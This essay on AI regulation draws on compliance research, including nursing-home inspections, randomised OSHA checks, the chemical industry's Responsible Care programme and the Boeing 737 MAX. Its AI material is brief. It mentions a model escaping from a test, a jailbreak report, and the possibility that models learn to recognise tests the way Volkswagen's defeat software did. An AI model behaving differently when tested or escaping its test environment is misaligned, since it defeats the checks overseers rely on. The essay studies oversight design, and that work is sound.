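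A frontier developer also has more layers of management than a nursing home. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, gave professionals hypothetical cases of corporate wrongdoing and found that fairness and legitimacy mattered only to managers who dealt directly with regulators. At an AI company, government testers might therefore win over the safety team without influencing the executive who sets the launch date.

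### How belief in legitimacy differs from legitimacy

In a field experiment in Vietnam, Malesky and Taussig gave some firms the chance to comment on a draft rule about hazardous chemicals (*Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*). Afterwards, these firms had a better opinion of the government's regulatory authority and were more likely to let government-affiliated auditors in.

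This is useful for a regulator that needs access to a company's records. But Vietnam is a one-party state, and inviting firms to comment gave citizens no vote. On a democratic view of authority, the government had hardly any more right to be obeyed than before, even though firms thought more highly of it.

Tyler and the researchers who followed him measure belief in legitimacy, meaning whether people think they ought to obey, rather than legitimacy itself, meaning whether they really ought to. Developers might all obey a courteous AI regulator whose safety test is useless, and all disobey a rude one whose test is excellent. Raz's criterion for legitimacy would favour the second regulator, at least if its developers could see how good the test was. *The limits of procedural justice* makes the related point that policing methods that win compliance still need moral and legal scrutiny.

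Belief still matters to legitimacy in one respect, because a regulator that nobody believes in can't coordinate competing developers.

### Persuading first and punishing later

Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres turned some of these ideas into a theory of enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes their enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator starts at the base by explaining a rule and trying to persuade the firm to follow it. If the firm refuses, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to fines, and finally to measures such as revoking a licence. Most cases should end near the base, partly because firms know the regulator can impose harsher measures.

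Under this approach, the government would have responded to Amazon's jailbreak report by first showing Anthropic the evidence and agreeing with it on a date for a fix. It would have issued a formal warning and a temporary restriction only if Anthropic refused. In June the government went from private calls to a worldwide licence requirement in one day, although officials would say that Anthropic had already turned down a request. The European Commission's powers fit the pyramid better, since they run from requests for information up to a recall.

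Evidence supports parts of the theory. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Braithwaite, 1994) found that compliance in the nursing homes improved after visits from inspectors who criticised failures while still treating managers with respect, and fell after visits from inspectors who stigmatised managers. Tolerant inspectors had results in between. Parker and Nielsen found that the minority of Australian businesses that saw the competition regulator as both strong and fair had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) notes that hardly anyone has tested the theory as a whole.

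Penalties that seem unfair can hurt the people a rule protects. The head of an American nursing home association told Makkai and Braithwaite that an administrator who resented a fine would recover the money by cutting residents' meat and eggs. An AI company might similarly pay a fine out of its safety budget, so a regulator should check that budget afterwards.

Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) adds that the approach works best when the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly and the firm cares about its long-term future. Frontier developers mostly meet both conditions. But starting with persuasion makes sense only if being ignored once wouldn't cause serious harm. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, the regulator would have to start near the top of the pyramid.

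### Inspections that reduced injuries

A nursing home's rating is still an inspector's opinion, so to find out whether regulation reduces harm, researchers need to count something like injuries. Because regulators usually inspect the most dangerous workplaces, simply comparing inspected workplaces with others could make inspections appear to cause accidents. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even statistical adjustments for this difference can give highly inaccurate results.

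California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which made it possible to compare inspected and uninspected workplaces fairly. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more in the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced jobs or sales, or put firms out of business.

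This is good evidence that a regulator can make firms safer than they would be if left alone, which is roughly what Raz's test requires. The employers presumably knew their own machines better than the inspectors did, and the visits still reduced injuries. But an inspection combines advice, orders and the threat of a fine, and we can't tell from the study which worked. An employer that fixed a saw to avoid a fine would count as a success even if it felt no duty to obey.

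### The chemical industry's promise to improve

The American chemical industry tried to improve without a regulator. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. In 1989 its main trade association started a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required no outside checks and had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

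King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took the emissions that facilities had to report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size in the same part of the industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the industry's self-regulation program.

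Members then improved no faster than other firms, and possibly more slowly. In the main comparison, members' yearly improvement relative to their peers was about a ninth of a standard deviation lower. After the programme began, the yearly reduction in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points at firms outside it and by about 2 at member firms. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the difference in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

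King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a smoke screen by making careless firms look like careful ones. They contrast the scheme with the nuclear industry's self-regulation after the Three Mile Island accident, which researchers have considered highly successful. The nuclear industry body could pass its findings to a government regulator that could shut a plant.

The chemical industry later strengthened its programme. In 2002 its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system, and that a new security programme required third-party checks. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of programmes that work.

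An AI developer that has signed a pledge may have a moral duty to keep it. But the chemical industry's experience gives the public little reason to expect it will, unless someone outside the AI industry checks.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Government oversight doesn't help much either if the regulator depends on the firm's own judgement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA at first left 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing's employees. By November 2016 it had left them 79 of 91, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020.

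The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but Boeing did not submit certification documents describing it, and key FAA engineers told the inspector general that they had not known about it. A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

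The House transportation committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX and published its report in September 2020. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did work on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA also let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, although its own analysis predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed. Boeing and the FAA both told the committee that the aircraft had complied with the rules.

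A company can't reasonably treat a regulator's approval as a second opinion if the company's own employees made the judgement behind it. The same would be true of approval from an AI regulator that only reread the developer's test results.

Delegation isn't always disastrous. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and American airlines went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash. The arrangement was most dangerous where a design was new, commercial pressure was strong and the FAA didn't know what to ask about, and all three conditions often hold for new AI models.

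### How AI companies have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check on AI companies' promises. It covers eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023, on subjects such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. The paper divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scores the 16 companies that signed, giving a point for each item that a company's own public documents show it met.

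| | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple (joined in 2024) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their weights, but some of them may have good security and sensibly say nothing about it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did. Wang and colleagues used only documents available by the end of 2024, so the scores are also nearly two years old.

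High scores can mislead too. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many of them made no models that produce either. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to the same government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. Every company also reported what its models could do, which helps to advertise them. The researchers could not tell how much of this the companies would have done anyway. The scores therefore measure published evidence of compliance and show very little about whether the commitments made anyone safer.

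In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues rated twelve safety frameworks published by AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure the content of the frameworks, not whether companies follow them.

It is harder to establish whether a company has followed its framework. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise it made at a summit in Seoul, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the framework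 required them only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Because SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, ambiguous wording in a framework also makes the company's legal duty ambiguous.

Under the European code of practice, signatories send the AI Office detailed reports on their models, so officials can see more than Wang and colleagues could. Outsiders can't score compliance the way Wang and colleagues did, because much of this material is confidential.

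### The incident that OpenAI did not formally report

The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are the first real test of the EU's rules. They may clarify whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test, but they have not yet shown whether the Act makes developers safer.

The RubyGems incident illustrates how little a regulator can learn from the number of reports it receives. It happened in May, but the public heard about it only in September, from independent researchers. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

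OpenAI may have acted within the law, since the Act does not clearly define a serious incident. But if every developer reported only its worst incidents, the AI Office would miss smaller ones that might have served as warnings. A developer that reports no incidents might have very safe models, poor monitoring or a narrow reading of the rules.

Outside pressure seems to have had some effect. Earlier in September, the Commission had urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. Two days before Euractiv's article, OpenAI disclosed further cases of its models behaving unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. These steps also followed the researchers' disclosure and much other criticism, so it is unclear how much the law contributed.

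### How compliance can get in the way of safety

Required tests take up time that a safety team could have spent on other tests. Suppose a careful company can run 100 tests before a launch and would find 8 of a model's 10 dangerous faults if it chose them all itself. A directive requires 60 tests, which find 3 of the faults, and the company's remaining 40 tests find another 3. The company complies fully but finds 6 faults instead of 8. A careless company that would have run only 20 tests and found 2 faults now runs the required 60 and finds 3. With these invented numbers, the directive helps overall only if there are more than two careless companies for every careful one.

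A careful company must still run the prescribed tests, because every company thinks it is careful. But it can hire more testers and ask the regulator to let it replace a prescribed test with a better one. If the regulator never agrees, careful companies will gradually come to treat testing as a formality.

Companies can also design a product to pass the test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had written software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. On the road, some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI developer could unintentionally produce a similar result by training a model until it passes a known set of questions. The model might also learn to recognise tests, a possibility that Britain's AI Security Institute could not rule out in July. Secret and changing tests make both problems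 less likely, but they make it harder for developers to judge how good the regulator is.

A duty to report some things can encourage firms to stay silent about everything else. According to the House committee, Boeing employees noted in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A lawyer at an AI company might advise engineers not to investigate a strange result too closely, in case they find something the company has to report.

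Aviation has a partial remedy for this. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI regulator could offer similar protection for near misses, while keeping penalties for companies that hide serious incidents. The regulator would then learn about more near misses, and engineers would have less reason to ignore them.

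### Why frontier developers are hard to study

None of this evidence shows whether frontier developers obey because they accept a regulator's authority. Anthropic switched its models off within hours of the June letter, but the letter threatened criminal penalties, which could also explain why it complied. The results from nursing homes might also hold for the engineers who work with government testers, but nobody has checked.

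We also don't know whether the developers that comply most are the safest. Levine and colleagues needed 818 workplaces to detect the effect of inspections, and even then the true effect on injury rates could have been anywhere from about 2% to 18%. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. King and Lenox had ten years of emissions figures that the law required facilities to report, while AI regulators have a few months of incident reports, which depend on what each company notices and chooses to disclose. A rise in reports could therefore mean that models had become more dangerous or that companies were reporting more honestly.

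A regulator could still learn from experiments inside companies. It could randomly choose half of a developer's test environments for unannounced inspections, then compare how often inspected and uninspected environments were accidentally left connected to the internet. That mistake was behind Anthropic's four incidents, and it is common enough to count. The experiment would show whether inspections make developers more careful in their daily work, but not whether they would hold back a model that could help start an epidemic.
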